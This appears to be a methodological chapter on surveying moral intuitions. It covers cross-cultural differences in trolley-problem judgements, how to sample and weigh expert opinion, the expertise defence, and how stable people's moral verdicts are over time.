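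A theory that also specifies *how much* worse pushing is faces a harder test. In the 42-country study, estimates of the gap between switch and loop varied less among countries with larger samples, as expected if the true gap is about the same everywhere. Estimates of the gap between loop and footbridge varied more among those countries. Chance should produce less variation in large samples, so countries probably differ in how strongly people object to pushing.

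### Intentions in small-scale societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people take an agent's reasons into account when they judge an act. They used the same procedure in eight traditional small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and people who grow crops in gardens, and in two Western societies, one urban and one rural. The influence of intentions varied substantially, and in some cases intentions made no difference.

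The news site Medical Xpress (2016) summarises the results more mildly, reporting that people in all ten societies considered intentions and circumstances, but those in the two Western societies gave them more weight. The two summaries can both be true if people who ignored intention for one kind of wrong considered it for another. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the pattern in industrialised societies may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than anything inherent in moral judgement.

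The samples were small, with about 320 people in total and about 32 in each society. If half of those 32 people hear about a deliberate act and half about an accident, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their average ratings is about ±0.7 standard deviations. A moderate effect of intention could easily be missed in a single society, but chance is a less likely explanation for a consistent difference between the Western societies and the rest.

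Part of the pattern did recur across the eight small-scale societies. *Asking ‘why?’ enhances theory of mind* notes that people there, like Americans, cared more about intention when they judged harms such as murder than when they judged violations of purity such as incest. The results therefore count against the theory that intention always matters a great deal, but not against the theory that it matters more for harm than for impurity.

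Small-scale societies also differ from one another, so findings from one remote village may not apply to others. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous people in the Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several, whereas *Small-scale utilitarianism* describes high acceptance of such sacrifices among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua.

### Knobe against Stich and Machery

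Joshua Knobe, who devised the case of the chairman and the environment, claims that intuitions vary remarkably little between groups. Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, published in 2019, cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants in which effects first seen in one group also appeared in others. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accused him of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that reported demographic differences, and put the total number of participants at more than 40 million. (That total is far too high, because it counts each of the Moral Machine's 39.61 million decisions as a participant. Without the three largest studies, it is about 93,000.)

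The two sides count differences in different ways. Stich and Machery include any reported difference, whatever its size, and they interpret "demographic" broadly enough to cover personality, thinking style and training in philosophy. Knobe asks whether a pattern found in one group recurs in another. Suppose 90% of one population approve of the action in the switch case and 60% approve in the footbridge case, while in another population the figures are 60% and 30%. Stich and Machery could correctly list a 30-point difference between the populations on each case. Knobe would reply, also correctly, that both populations distinguish the cases by the same amount.

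Some studies could appear on either list. *Intuitive Moral Judgments Are Robust Across Variation in Gender, Education, Politics and Religion* is among the 100 studies Stich and Machery list, because it found a gender difference. It had 8,778 participants, and in a sample that large, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that he never denied that groups differ. He points out that one experiment in developmental psychology can show both that children's answers differ from adults' and that children share a surprising adult pattern. For example, by the age of four, children tend to call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, and younger children can hardly follow the story.

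He then examined studies that Stich and Machery had cited against him. In one, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat gave a version of the chairman story to people in several cultures, and the usual asymmetry between harm and help was reversed in some of them. In Samoa and Vanuatu, the person in the story was a High Chief. The researchers suspected that deference to chiefs explained the result, so they told some Samoan and ni-Vanuatu respondents the same story about a commoner. These respondents were far less inclined to say that the commoner had helped intentionally. The groups' original disagreement therefore seems to have been about chiefs rather than about what makes an act intentional.

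Stich and Machery rightly point out that the demographic differences that failed to replicate had all come from two deliberately provocative papers, which attracted sceptics. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had published an attempt to replicate any of the cross-cultural or developmental studies on Knobe's original list. They also argue that professional philosophers are a group with unusual intuitions, which Knobe concedes. They fear that researchers who come to believe that intuitions are robust across populations will stop studying groups whose views philosophers have long ignored.

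Neither list shows how often populations differ, because each side picked studies that illustrated its claim. To find out, somebody would have to choose the cases and the groups without knowing the results, then report the size of every difference, however small.

Knobe's position is also weaker for ethics than the title of *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (Knobe 2020) suggests. Many of his best examples concern knowledge, personal identity and free will. He suggests that culture may have little effect on such intuitions because parents hardly ever discuss these questions with their children, whereas they talk a great deal about morality and religion. If so, we should expect culture to matter most for moral judgements. Knobe also says that the tension people feel between opposite answers is stable, not the answers they choose. The trolley results fit this well, since people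 in many countries could feel drawn both to save the five and to leave the man alone, yet resolve the conflict differently. But anyone who uses the percentage who approve as a target has to side with Stich and Machery, because that percentage varies between countries.

### Whether the question means the same thing

An apparent difference between two populations may come from the wording of the questionnaire. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries think that diverting the trolley is right, 20% think it merely permissible and 20% think it wrong. In the first country, researchers ask whether the act is permissible, and 80% say yes. In the second, the translator has used a word closer to "right", and 60% say yes. The researchers would report a 20-point cultural difference even though the two populations have the same views.

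Researchers usually check a translated survey by *back-translation*, as Awad and colleagues did. A second translator turns the translated text back into the original language, and the researchers compare the two versions. This catches outright mistakes, but a word can translate back correctly and still cover different acts in the two languages. According to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, the everyday concept of immoral behaviour differs between Eastern and Western cultures.

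*Measurement invariance* means that a set of questions relates to what it is supposed to measure in the same way in each group. Suppose each respondent has some underlying willingness to accept sacrifices, η, and rates several cases. A common model for each rating is

rating = τ + λη + error

where λ says how strongly answers to that case depend on the person's willingness, and τ is the rating the case would get from someone whose η is zero. The researcher first checks that the cases measure a single attitude in both groups. She then forces λ to be equal across the groups, and after that τ, and sees whether the model fits clearly worse. Only if both are equal can she treat a difference in average ratings as a difference in willingness. She needs several cases to do this, since a single question provides nothing to compare it with.

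Suppose λ is 1 throughout, and people in country A rate switch, loop and footbridge 7, 6 and 4 on average. If people in country B rate them 7, 6 and 2, footbridge fails the test. The translated word for "push" may suggest malice, or people in B may object more strongly to pushing. A researcher cannot tell from the statistics whether the cause is a bad translation or a moral disagreement, so she has to investigate, as Robbins and his colleagues did when they replaced the chief with a commoner.

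If people in B give 6, 5 and 3 instead, the questions pass. But a harsher translation of "acceptable" could have lowered all three ratings by a point, and she would mistake this for lower willingness. To check for such a shift, she can add a case she expects everyone to agree on, such as stealing a beggar's coins for fun, and see whether B's ratings are lower there too. She can also randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other, though some people may judge differently when they read in a second language. Comparing the order of the cases is safer than comparing the level of the ratings, because a uniform shift doesn't change the order.

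People in different populations can interpret the same survey question differently, even when it is translated perfectly. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, studied responses to incest in Madagascar, where people say that catastrophe follows even if the couple did not know they were related. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people understand the role of intention in blame, though they seem to ignore it, because they are also thinking about a separate and more troubling question, what incest would do to society. A survey that asked only "how bad is this?" would mix judgements of blame with concerns about society. Sousa and Swiney (2016), in *Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar*, object that Astuti and Bloch never make clear which moral judgements they mean, so the difficulty of separating these questions also affects researchers who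 spend years with the people they study. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, make a similar point about economic games, which people in different societies may play differently because they interpret them differently.

The setting of a story also affects how people judge it. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people tend to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. A story set in an American city may therefore seem less serious to a villager in Fiji than to an American. Setting the villager's version in Fiji solves that problem, but then the two groups are no longer judging the same case.

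### One target, several, or only the shared cases

When populations really differ, the researcher has to decide what a theory should match. Suppose country A has four times the population of country B, and the shares who approve are as follows.

| | Country A | Country B | Pooled, countries count equally | Pooled, people count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 80% |
| Footbridge | 58% | 25% | 41.5% | 51.4% |

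A single pooled target is simple, and it is what someone needs if one policy must apply to both countries. But the majority verdict on footbridge depends on whether each country or each person counts equally, and a researcher can't use survey data to decide between them. If each country counts equally, the verdict is "not permissible", and a theory that permits pushing would lose a point even though most people across the two countries agree with it. Pooling can also hide a theory's failure in one country. A psychological theory that matches 80% of answers in nine countries and 30% in a tenth averages 75%, but it is not a universal account of how people judge.

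Setting a separate target for each population makes that failure visible. A psychologist who claims universality should therefore report the score in every country. A normative theory faces a different problem. If pushing the man is wrong everywhere, most people in country A are mistaken, and a supporter of the theory should explain why in a way that does not apply equally to country B. A relativist, who thinks that what is right depends on a society's norms, does not have to explain any such mistake. The supporter of a universal theory may have a better reply, which is that respondents in the two countries imagined different facts. If people in B assume that the dead man's family would take revenge on several others, even a theory that favours the fewest deaths could forbid pushing him there. The researcher can test this by stating in the story that nobody else will be harmed.

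The last option is to keep only the cases on which populations agree. This protects a universal theory from the charge that it merely reflects one culture, but fewer cases remain as more populations are surveyed. If each new population rejected the consensus on a random 5% of the remaining cases, only about 12% of the original cases would be left after adding 41 countries to the first. Real disagreements probably cluster on the same cases, so the number would fall more slowly, but the footbridge case would be among the first removed.

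She could keep cases like footbridge by using a shared order of approval as the target. People in A and B disagree about whether pushing is permissible, but both groups approve of it less often than of diverting the trolley. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* reports another kind of agreement, among people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil. A theory of how people judge can be universal in the weaker sense that it describes what populations share, even where their verdicts differ. But a normative theory also has to specify which acts are permissible, and the order doesn't determine that. For example, the order from the 42 countries fits both a theory that permits only the diversion in switch and one that also permits the diversion in loop.

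## Sampling experts

People in many countries find pushing the man off the footbridge harder to accept than diverting the trolley, but they disagree about whether pushing him is permissible. A researcher who wants to know who is right might turn to people who have studied such questions for years. She has to decide which people count as experts, how to reach them, and whether their answers are better evidence than anyone else's.

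### Who counts as a moral expert

Researchers choose moral experts by their training, publications or jobs, because nobody has a list of correct moral verdicts to check them against. These criteria indicate different kinds of knowledge. Moral philosophers know the main theories and the arguments for and against them. Bioethicists, who may have trained in law, medicine or philosophy, know how those arguments apply to moral questions in medicine and biology, such as abortion and transplants. Clinicians have seen what dialysis does to patients, and officials know which rules a hospital can enforce. Many philosophers accept that all these people know something useful, but deny that any of them is better than the rest of us at telling right from wrong. Rawls did not require his competent judges to have studied ethics.

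The claim being tested should determine which experts to survey. A researcher who wants to know whether people who understand utilitarianism accept its verdicts needs to survey philosophers. If she wants to know which patients should get kidneys first, and the dispute is partly about how patients fare while they wait, clinicians may be more useful.

Doctors are the easiest of these groups to sample. For *“Righteous Minds” in Health Care*, researchers mailed a questionnaire in 2009 to 2,000 practising physicians, drawn at random from a database meant to include every licensed physician in the United States. Clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on difficult cases, are harder to list. *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for* describes a 2020 survey sent to an email list of more than 1,000 clinical ethicists and other interested people, who were free to pass it on. Forwarding reaches people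 outside the list, but it makes the response rate impossible to calculate because nobody knows how many people received the survey.

Researchers can usually find officials because they hold named posts, but officials may not know the vocabulary. In the surveys behind *Policymakers' engagement with ethicists to improve public health in the United States*, researchers first explained to policymakers what bioethicists do. The researchers also told them that some policymakers had never thought about bioethicists, which made it easier for respondents to admit that they hadn't either.

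The topic of a survey can also affect which experts reply. For *The use of empirical research in bioethics*, researchers invited scholars at bioethics centres in 12 European countries, and more than half did not respond. The researchers suspect that many of those who didn't did philosophical work and thought a survey about empirical methods was irrelevant to them. A survey about moral theories might get fewer replies from empirical researchers for the same reason.

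### Three samples of ethicists

David Bourget and David Chalmers tried to reach a whole profession with the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. They listed the permanent and tenure-track staff of philosophy departments with at least four members in six mainly English-speaking countries, and added philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. They emailed each person up to three times.

Pierson, Gibert and colleagues surveyed American bioethicists in *Bioethicists Today* (2024). They tried to contact everyone who had presented at the 2021 or 2022 conference of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities or was affiliated with an American training programme in bioethics.

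Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, checked a questionnaire that measures how utilitarian a person's moral outlook is. For this they needed experts who strongly accepted or strongly rejected utilitarianism, rather than a representative sample. They emailed the mailing lists of institutes that leaned towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and of others that leaned against it, such as the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. More than half of the people they analysed were graduate students, and only 6% were full professors.

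| | PhilPapers Survey | Pierson and colleagues | Kahane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Departmental staff lists | Conference presenters and people in training programmes | Mailing lists of selected institutes |
| People invited | 7,685 | 1,713 | Unknown |
| People who completed it | 1,785 (23%) | 824 (48%) | 86, of whom 81 were analysed |
| Best use | Estimating how common a view is among philosophers | Estimating how common a view is among US bioethicists | Comparing utilitarians with their opponents |

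A sample of experts deliberately chosen to include different camps cannot show how common each camp is. Of Kahane and colleagues' 81 experts, 36 (44%) described themselves as some kind of consequentialist. In the PhilPapers Survey, only 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, even counting those who also endorsed a rival theory.

The other two surveys can estimate such shares, but only if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Meng's formula gives the error in a non-random sample. Suppose opinion on a question is evenly split, and the correlation between replying and holding one of the views is 0.05. The result would be wrong by about 4.5 percentage points with a 23% response rate, and by about 2.6 with a 48% response rate. One advantage of surveying experts is that departmental websites often show the rank and specialism of people who never replied, so researchers can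 check whether, say, ethicists responded more often than logicians, and reweight the answers if so.

A high response rate does not correct for people missing from the list. Fox and Wasserman (2024), in *Coverage Error and Generalizability*, raised this concern about the American bioethics survey. A hospital ethicist who neither teaches nor gives conference talks could not have been invited.

Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, offer a partial check by comparing the American survey with their own. They used a different sampling frame, which consisted of people who had published in nine bioethics journals in 2021 and the editors of those journals and ten others, and got 200 replies. In the American survey 87% thought abortion permissible, compared with 77.5% in theirs. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is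 unlikely to be due to chance. But their respondents were more permissive about assisted dying, so they were not simply more conservative. Of them, 73.5% accepted voluntary active euthanasia, while 59% of the American bioethicists accepted clinicians helping patients to end their own lives. The questions and answer scales also differed, so nobody can tell how much of either gap comes from the sampling frame. Still, a researcher who reports that "87% of bioethicists" accept abortion should say which bioethicists were surveyed and what they were asked.

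### Whether training improves moral judgement

Philosophers can defend relying on their own intuitions over surveys of the public by arguing that training has made those intuitions better, an argument known as the *expertise defence*. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less affected by irrelevant factors. Researchers can test for irrelevant influences without knowing which verdicts are correct. They vary something that should make no difference, such as the order of the cases, and see whether the verdicts change.

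In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of cases affected the moral judgements of professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. The cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether a careless person deserves more blame when the carelessness happens to hurt someone). Order affected all three groups to a similar extent. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is evidence against the view that philosophers judge cases by settled principles, since the principles they endorsed seemed to follow from the cases they had just read.

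Suppose that, because of an order effect, 60% of philosophers judge an act permissible when they read about it first, but only 45% do when they read about it second. At least 15% of them would then have answered differently in the other order. If the right answer doesn't depend on the order, each of those people is wrong in one of the two orders, whichever answer is right.

An order effect could be reasonable in a member of the public who is new to these cases. After judging it wrong to push the man, they may notice a consideration that also counts against diverting the trolley. This defence is weaker for philosophers, because most of them encountered the cases long ago.

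In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested the defence under more favourable conditions. They recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and compared them with academics from other fields. Everyone judged two trolley cases and two versions of a problem about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In both versions, one programme will certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The first version describes the certain option as saving 200 people, and the second describes it as one in which 400 people die. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the problem in 1981, 72% of their respondents chose the certain option in the first version, but only 22% did in the second.

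Wording and order affected the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with the cases, had stable opinions about them or were experts on the issues.

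*Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) measured expertise with a validated test of knowledge of the free will debate, which is a better measure than a degree or a job. Extraverts tend to be more willing than introverts to say that a person can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determined the act, and this link with personality persisted among people who scored high on the test. If personality partly determines which answer seems right, members of a profession that attracts one kind of personality could agree for that reason alone. But researchers cannot assign personalities at random, so this evidence is less direct than the evidence from the experiments on order.

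Tobia and his colleagues reported that both philosophers and other people judged an act differently depending on whether the story was about themselves or someone else. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested this again with an experiment designed to detect fairly small effects, and concluded that the effect probably does not exist in either group.

It was one of five effects they tested in moral philosophers and laypeople. The others were the disease problem, the influence of an irrelevant extra option, the way people mentally group gains and losses, and a simple change of emphasis. In the story for the last of these, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise to lure it towards himself, but it will kill a fisherman on the way. Half the participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers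 being saved". The other half rated a claim that mentioned only the fisherman being killed. Everyone read the five stories in the same order.

The changes taken together affected both groups, somewhat less among philosophers, though not significantly so. On its own, only the disease problem significantly affected philosophers, whereas laypeople were also affected by the wording of the shark story. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage for philosophers. The evidence for that is shaky, because they conceded to a reader that the laypeople's result would lose significance after correcting for testing five effects. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other also doesn't establish that the groups differ. Another reader objected that talk of killing may suggest a bad intention, in which case laypeople were responding to something relevant.

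These studies are strong evidence that training does not protect philosophers from order and framing effects, but weaker evidence against the claim that philosophers judge better overall. A doctor might be as easily misled as her patients by how a survival rate is worded, yet still be much better at diagnosis. But we have independent evidence of doctors' skill, because we can check their diagnoses against how illnesses develop. The expertise defence needs similar evidence of philosophers' skill in moral judgement. Until somebody provides it, researchers should randomise order and wording for philosophers as they do for the public.

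### When experts apply the theory under test

Training also creates a problem of circularity, which worried Rawls and would remain even if philosophers were immune to framing. If a utilitarian approves of pushing the man *because* utilitarianism implies that pushing him is right, that judgement provides no independent support for utilitarianism.

Responses to Kahane and colleagues' questionnaire show how closely experts' judgements can follow their theories. One part measures *instrumental harm*, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good, with items such as whether it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other measures *impartial beneficence*, the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, however much this demands of us, with items such as whether we should feel obliged to give a kidney to a stranger who needs one. Utilitarianism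 supports both. Among 282 members of the public, however, people who scored high on one part were only slightly more likely to score high on the other (a correlation of 0.14), whereas the correlation among the experts was 0.75.

How utilitarian experts rated themselves had a correlation of 0.69 with their scores for instrumental harm. The square of this is 0.48, so the ratings accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. Among the public, agreement with a statement of utilitarianism accounted for less than 3%.

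The way Kahane and colleagues recruited experts probably made the link look stronger than it is among philosophers generally. Suppose half of a sample comes from utilitarian institutes and half from their opponents, and that within each half the two scores are unrelated. If the halves differ by *d* standard deviations on both scores, the correlation in the whole sample is

*r* = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4)

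The correlation is 0.5 with *d* = 2 and about 0.75 with *d* = 3.5. It would be lower in a sample with fewer people at the extremes. The comparison still has some use, since the questionnaire was meant to separate the camps, but 0.75 should not be taken as the correlation among moral philosophers in general.

People may adopt a theory and then bring their judgements into line with it, or they may adopt the theory because they already judged that way, in which case the judgements could be evidence for it. Kahane and colleagues found no relation between years spent in philosophy and scores on the questionnaire, and its two parts were correlated about as strongly among graduate students (0.74) as among more senior people (0.78). If philosophers gradually made their judgements more consistent over a career, the correlation should have been weaker among the students. So either the change happens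 early, or people whose judgements already fit a theory are more likely to become moral philosophers. To find out which, someone would have to question students before their first ethics course and again several years later.

### Testing within camps

The simplest remedy is to record which theory each expert accepts and report the answers separately for each theory. In the invented example below, 90% of utilitarians and 20% of other philosophers think pushing the man is permissible, and two researchers each survey 100 people.

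| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians invited | 40 | 70 |
| Other philosophers invited | 60 | 30 |
| Utilitarians who permit pushing | 36 | 63 |
| Other philosophers who permit pushing | 12 | 6 |
| Total who permit pushing | 48% | 69% |

The majority view changes between the two surveys even though the shares within the camps stay at 90% and 20%. A researcher who published only the total would mostly be reporting how many experts she had sampled from each camp.

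The answers that go against an expert's own theory are the most informative. If a fifth of those who reject utilitarianism permit the push and a tenth of utilitarians forbid it, the experts in these minorities are not simply reciting a doctrine. A verdict that most people in every camp accept can't be due to one camp's theory, though everyone might have learned it from the same textbooks.

The order of the cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed, so a questionnaire that asks experts which theory they hold straight after the trolley cases will partly measure the effect of those cases. It is better to ask several weeks before, or to classify experts by what they have published. Respondents should also be able to choose more than one theory. In the PhilPapers Survey, 15% endorsed a combination of normative theories, and assigning these people to a single theory will make the comparison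 less precise.

The researcher can also ask philosophers who do not work on ethics. The PhilPapers Survey recorded specialisms, so she could compare ethicists with philosophers of physics, who know how to argue but have less at stake in whether utilitarianism succeeds. She can also choose new cases, because every ethicist already knows what their theory implies about the footbridge case. An experiment on ordinary driving by Cecchini and colleagues found no clear difference between ethicists who preferred different theories. In the survey of American bioethicists, by contrast, normative commitments did predict views on the issues, which included abortion and assisted dying. Many bioethicists have presumably had a position on these for years.

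Testing within camps also has a drawback. If some people became utilitarians because pushing the man seemed right to them, a researcher who discounts their answers discards judgements that support the theory. She should report all the answers by camp and let readers decide how much to discount them.

### Expert judgements about future welfare

Economists already use experts' moral judgements as numbers in formal models. Governments use a *social discount rate* to compare costs today, such as the cost of cutting carbon emissions, with benefits that arrive much later. At 2% a year, a benefit worth $1 million in 100 years counts as about $138,000 today, and at 4%, about $20,000.

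A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, divides the rate into parts:

discount rate = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is how fast people's consumption will grow, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. δ is the rate of *pure time preference*, which reduces the weight given to future people's welfare merely because it comes later. Choosing δ is largely a moral judgement, whereas *g* is a forecast. A utilitarian who thinks that everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, will set δ at or near zero.

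In 2018 Moritz Drupp and colleagues published a survey of more than 200 experts, mostly economists, on each part of this formula. The median recommended discount rate was 2%. Recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but more than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%.

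The choice between these averages greatly affects how much future welfare counts. With δ at zero, the welfare of someone living in 100 years counts as much as ours. At the median of 0.5%, it counts 61% as much, and at the mean of 1.1%, about a third as much. All three figures summarise the same answers, but a few very high rates pull up the mean.

Frikk Nesje and colleagues compared economists with philosophers in 2023, and concluded in their title that the two groups "agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons". For example, if growth is 1.6% a year, an economist who sets δ at 0.4% and η at 1 gets a discount rate of 2%, and so does a philosopher who sets δ at zero and η at 1.25. They can support the same policy, although only the philosopher gives future welfare full weight. To test a theory about what we owe to future people, a researcher should therefore compare it with the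 experts' answers about δ. Agreement on the overall rate is enough for a government choosing a discount rate, but it is weak evidence for or against the theory.

### When experts and the public disagree

Pierson and colleagues found that American bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion permissible and less likely to think it permissible to pay organ donors. Only 15% of the bioethicists accepted paying donors. *Bridging the Gap Between Bioethicists and the Public* (2024) reports that the survey also showed a gap between the views of bioethicists and clinicians.

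Philosophers also differ from the public on some trolley cases. In the PhilPapers Survey, 63% said one ought to switch the trolley and 13% said one ought not to, while 22% would push the man and 56% would not. The rest gave some other answer. Among those who chose a side, 83% would switch and 28% would push. The corresponding averages for visitors to the Moral Machine website were 81% and 51%. Philosophers therefore seem much more likely than those visitors to object to pushing, though the visitors were mostly young men and could not decline to choose.

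A researcher should check that a disagreement between experts and the public is real before deciding whom to believe. In the American survey, 63% of bioethicists said that preventing a death is equally important at any age, whereas Moral Machine visitors strongly preferred to save the young. But the bioethicists' answers to a similar question seemed to contradict that view. One of the survey's authors suspects that some respondents found it hard to choose between patients of different ages and used "equally important" to mean "unsure".

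A real disagreement between experts and the public may reflect who becomes an expert rather than what experts learn. Räsänen and colleagues found that 60.5% of the theists in their sample rejected the claim that abortion is permissible, compared with 10% of the atheists. At those rates, about 20% of a panel of theists and atheists would reject the claim if one-fifth were theists, and about 40% would if three-fifths were. Philosophers are much less religious than most populations, with 67% of the PhilPapers respondents accepting or leaning towards atheism. Researchers can compare religious experts with religious members of the public, and do the same for non-religious experts and non-religious members of the public. If the gap mostly disappears within these groups, expertise probably contributed little to it.

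If a gap remains between expert and public judgement, a researcher can test whether the experts' knowledge explains it. She could give a random half of her public sample the facts and arguments that experts consider most important, including arguments against the majority expert view, and give the other half unrelated reading of the same length. If support for paying kidney donors fell among people who had read the evidence on how such payments affect the poor, that would suggest that the experts' view depends on information the public lacks, which would be a reason to give their view more weight. If nobody changes their mind, the experts may be relying on a value that other people don't share, or on a theory that they were taught. The experiment cannot show who is right, because whether an argument persuades people does not establish whether it is good.

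How much weight a researcher should give experts' answers depends on why she collected them. If she wants to describe a population, the experts' verdicts are irrelevant unless the experts are that population. If she wants a fair public decision, experts can supply facts and point out inconsistencies, but their votes should not count for more than other people's without a further argument. If she is looking for moral truth, she needs a reason to trust one group on the particular question. Clinicians' experience may provide one when the dispute is about the burdens of treatment, but not when people agree on the facts and disagree about whether selling a kidney is degrading.

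It is usually better to score a theory against experts and the public separately, because an average would depend on how the two groups are weighted, as it does when countries are pooled. If 15% of experts and 55% of the public accept an act, supporters of a theory that permits it would have to explain why the people who know most about the subject are much less likely than the public to agree with them.

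## Measuring how reliable the judgements are

A 40-point gap between experts and the public would probably appear again in a second survey, but a five-point gap might not, because some people would answer differently a week later and a new sample would contain different people. Before faulting a theory for failing to predict survey answers, a researcher needs to know how much of the variation in those answers is predictable at all.

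### Three reasons why answers differ

People give different answers to the same case because they disagree about what is right, because their own answers vary from day to day, or because they imagine different situations when they read the same words. Researchers need different measurements to tell these causes apart.

Asking the same people again shows how much their answers vary from day to day. In the Canadian example, 80 of 100 people said diverting the trolley was permissible, and ten of the 100 changed their answer two weeks later. The variance of the individual answers is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a person says yes with probability *q* on any given day, the variance of that person's answers is *q*(1 − *q*), and the chance that their two answers differ is twice that. Since 10% of people changed their answer, the average day-to-day variance is half that, or 0.05. The other 0.11, or 69% of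 the total, comes from lasting differences between people.

Those lasting differences need not be moral. Someone who assumes that the bystander could shout a warning to the five will say no both times, just like someone who thinks it wrong to kill. To detect this, the researcher can ask everyone again, adding a sentence that nobody can hear a warning for a random half of the respondents and keeping the original wording for the rest. If 18% of the first group and 10% of the second change their answer, the added sentence accounts for about eight percentage points of the change in the first group.

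Comparing two wordings in separate groups doesn't show how many people's judgements depend on the wording. If 60% of one group approve and 50% of the other, the wording might affect only 10% of people, or it might move 35% one way and 25% the other. Both would produce the same 10-point difference. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers must show both wordings to the same people. They did so for four types of framing effect, and their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

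### How often people change their verdicts

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "neither", to rate whether the agent should do it. The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 288 of the 461 people they recruited, nearly all of them British. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

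| Dilemma | Correlation between the two ratings | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.69) | 55% (49 to 61) | 16% (12 to 21) |
| Gas | 0.55 (0.47 to 0.63) | 56% (50 to 62) | 20% (16 to 26) |
| Footbridge | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.77) | 48% (42 to 53) | 10% (7 to 14) |
| Transplant | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) | 30% (25 to 35) | 8% (5 to 11) |
| Expedition | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.72) | 55% (49 to 61) | 16% (12 to 21) |
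| Baby | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) | 51% (45 to 57) | 12% (9 to 16) |

On average, the correlation was 0.66, and 14% of people switched between "should" and "should not". About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of people crossed the midpoint at least once.

The transplant case shows why a correlation alone is a poor measure of stability. Fewer people changed their rating of it than of any other dilemma, yet its correlation was the second lowest. A correlation depends on how large the changes are relative to the differences between people, and those differences are small if almost everyone condemns the doctor. Researchers should also report the share of people who changed their rating.

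Changing one's mind after reflection would not be a defect, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round to test whether reflection explained the changes, and analysed the answers of 241 people. Someone who has found a good reason to change should stick to the new verdict, but people who had changed between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the instability therefore seems to have had little to do with reasons. The answers did become slightly more stable, with an average correlation of 0.74 between the second and third rounds, perhaps because people were forming a view or simply remembering what they had said.

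Judgements about trolley-style dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable. A 2017 study by Helzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between people's average answers to such dilemmas at two different times. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared such dilemmas with the items on two questionnaires about general moral principles and found similar stability on three measures.

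Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people analysed, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. They defined stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their most frequent choice. It was about 99% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86%, 86% and 88% for three controversial pairs. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about four points for each controversial pair. Only five people chose consistently on all six pairs.

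These percentages make people look more consistent than they are, because stability cannot fall below 50%. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59%. Someone with a score of 86% would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The scores also limit how accurate a model can be. Even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would get about one answer in seven wrong on the controversial pairs, because people depart from their usual choice that often.

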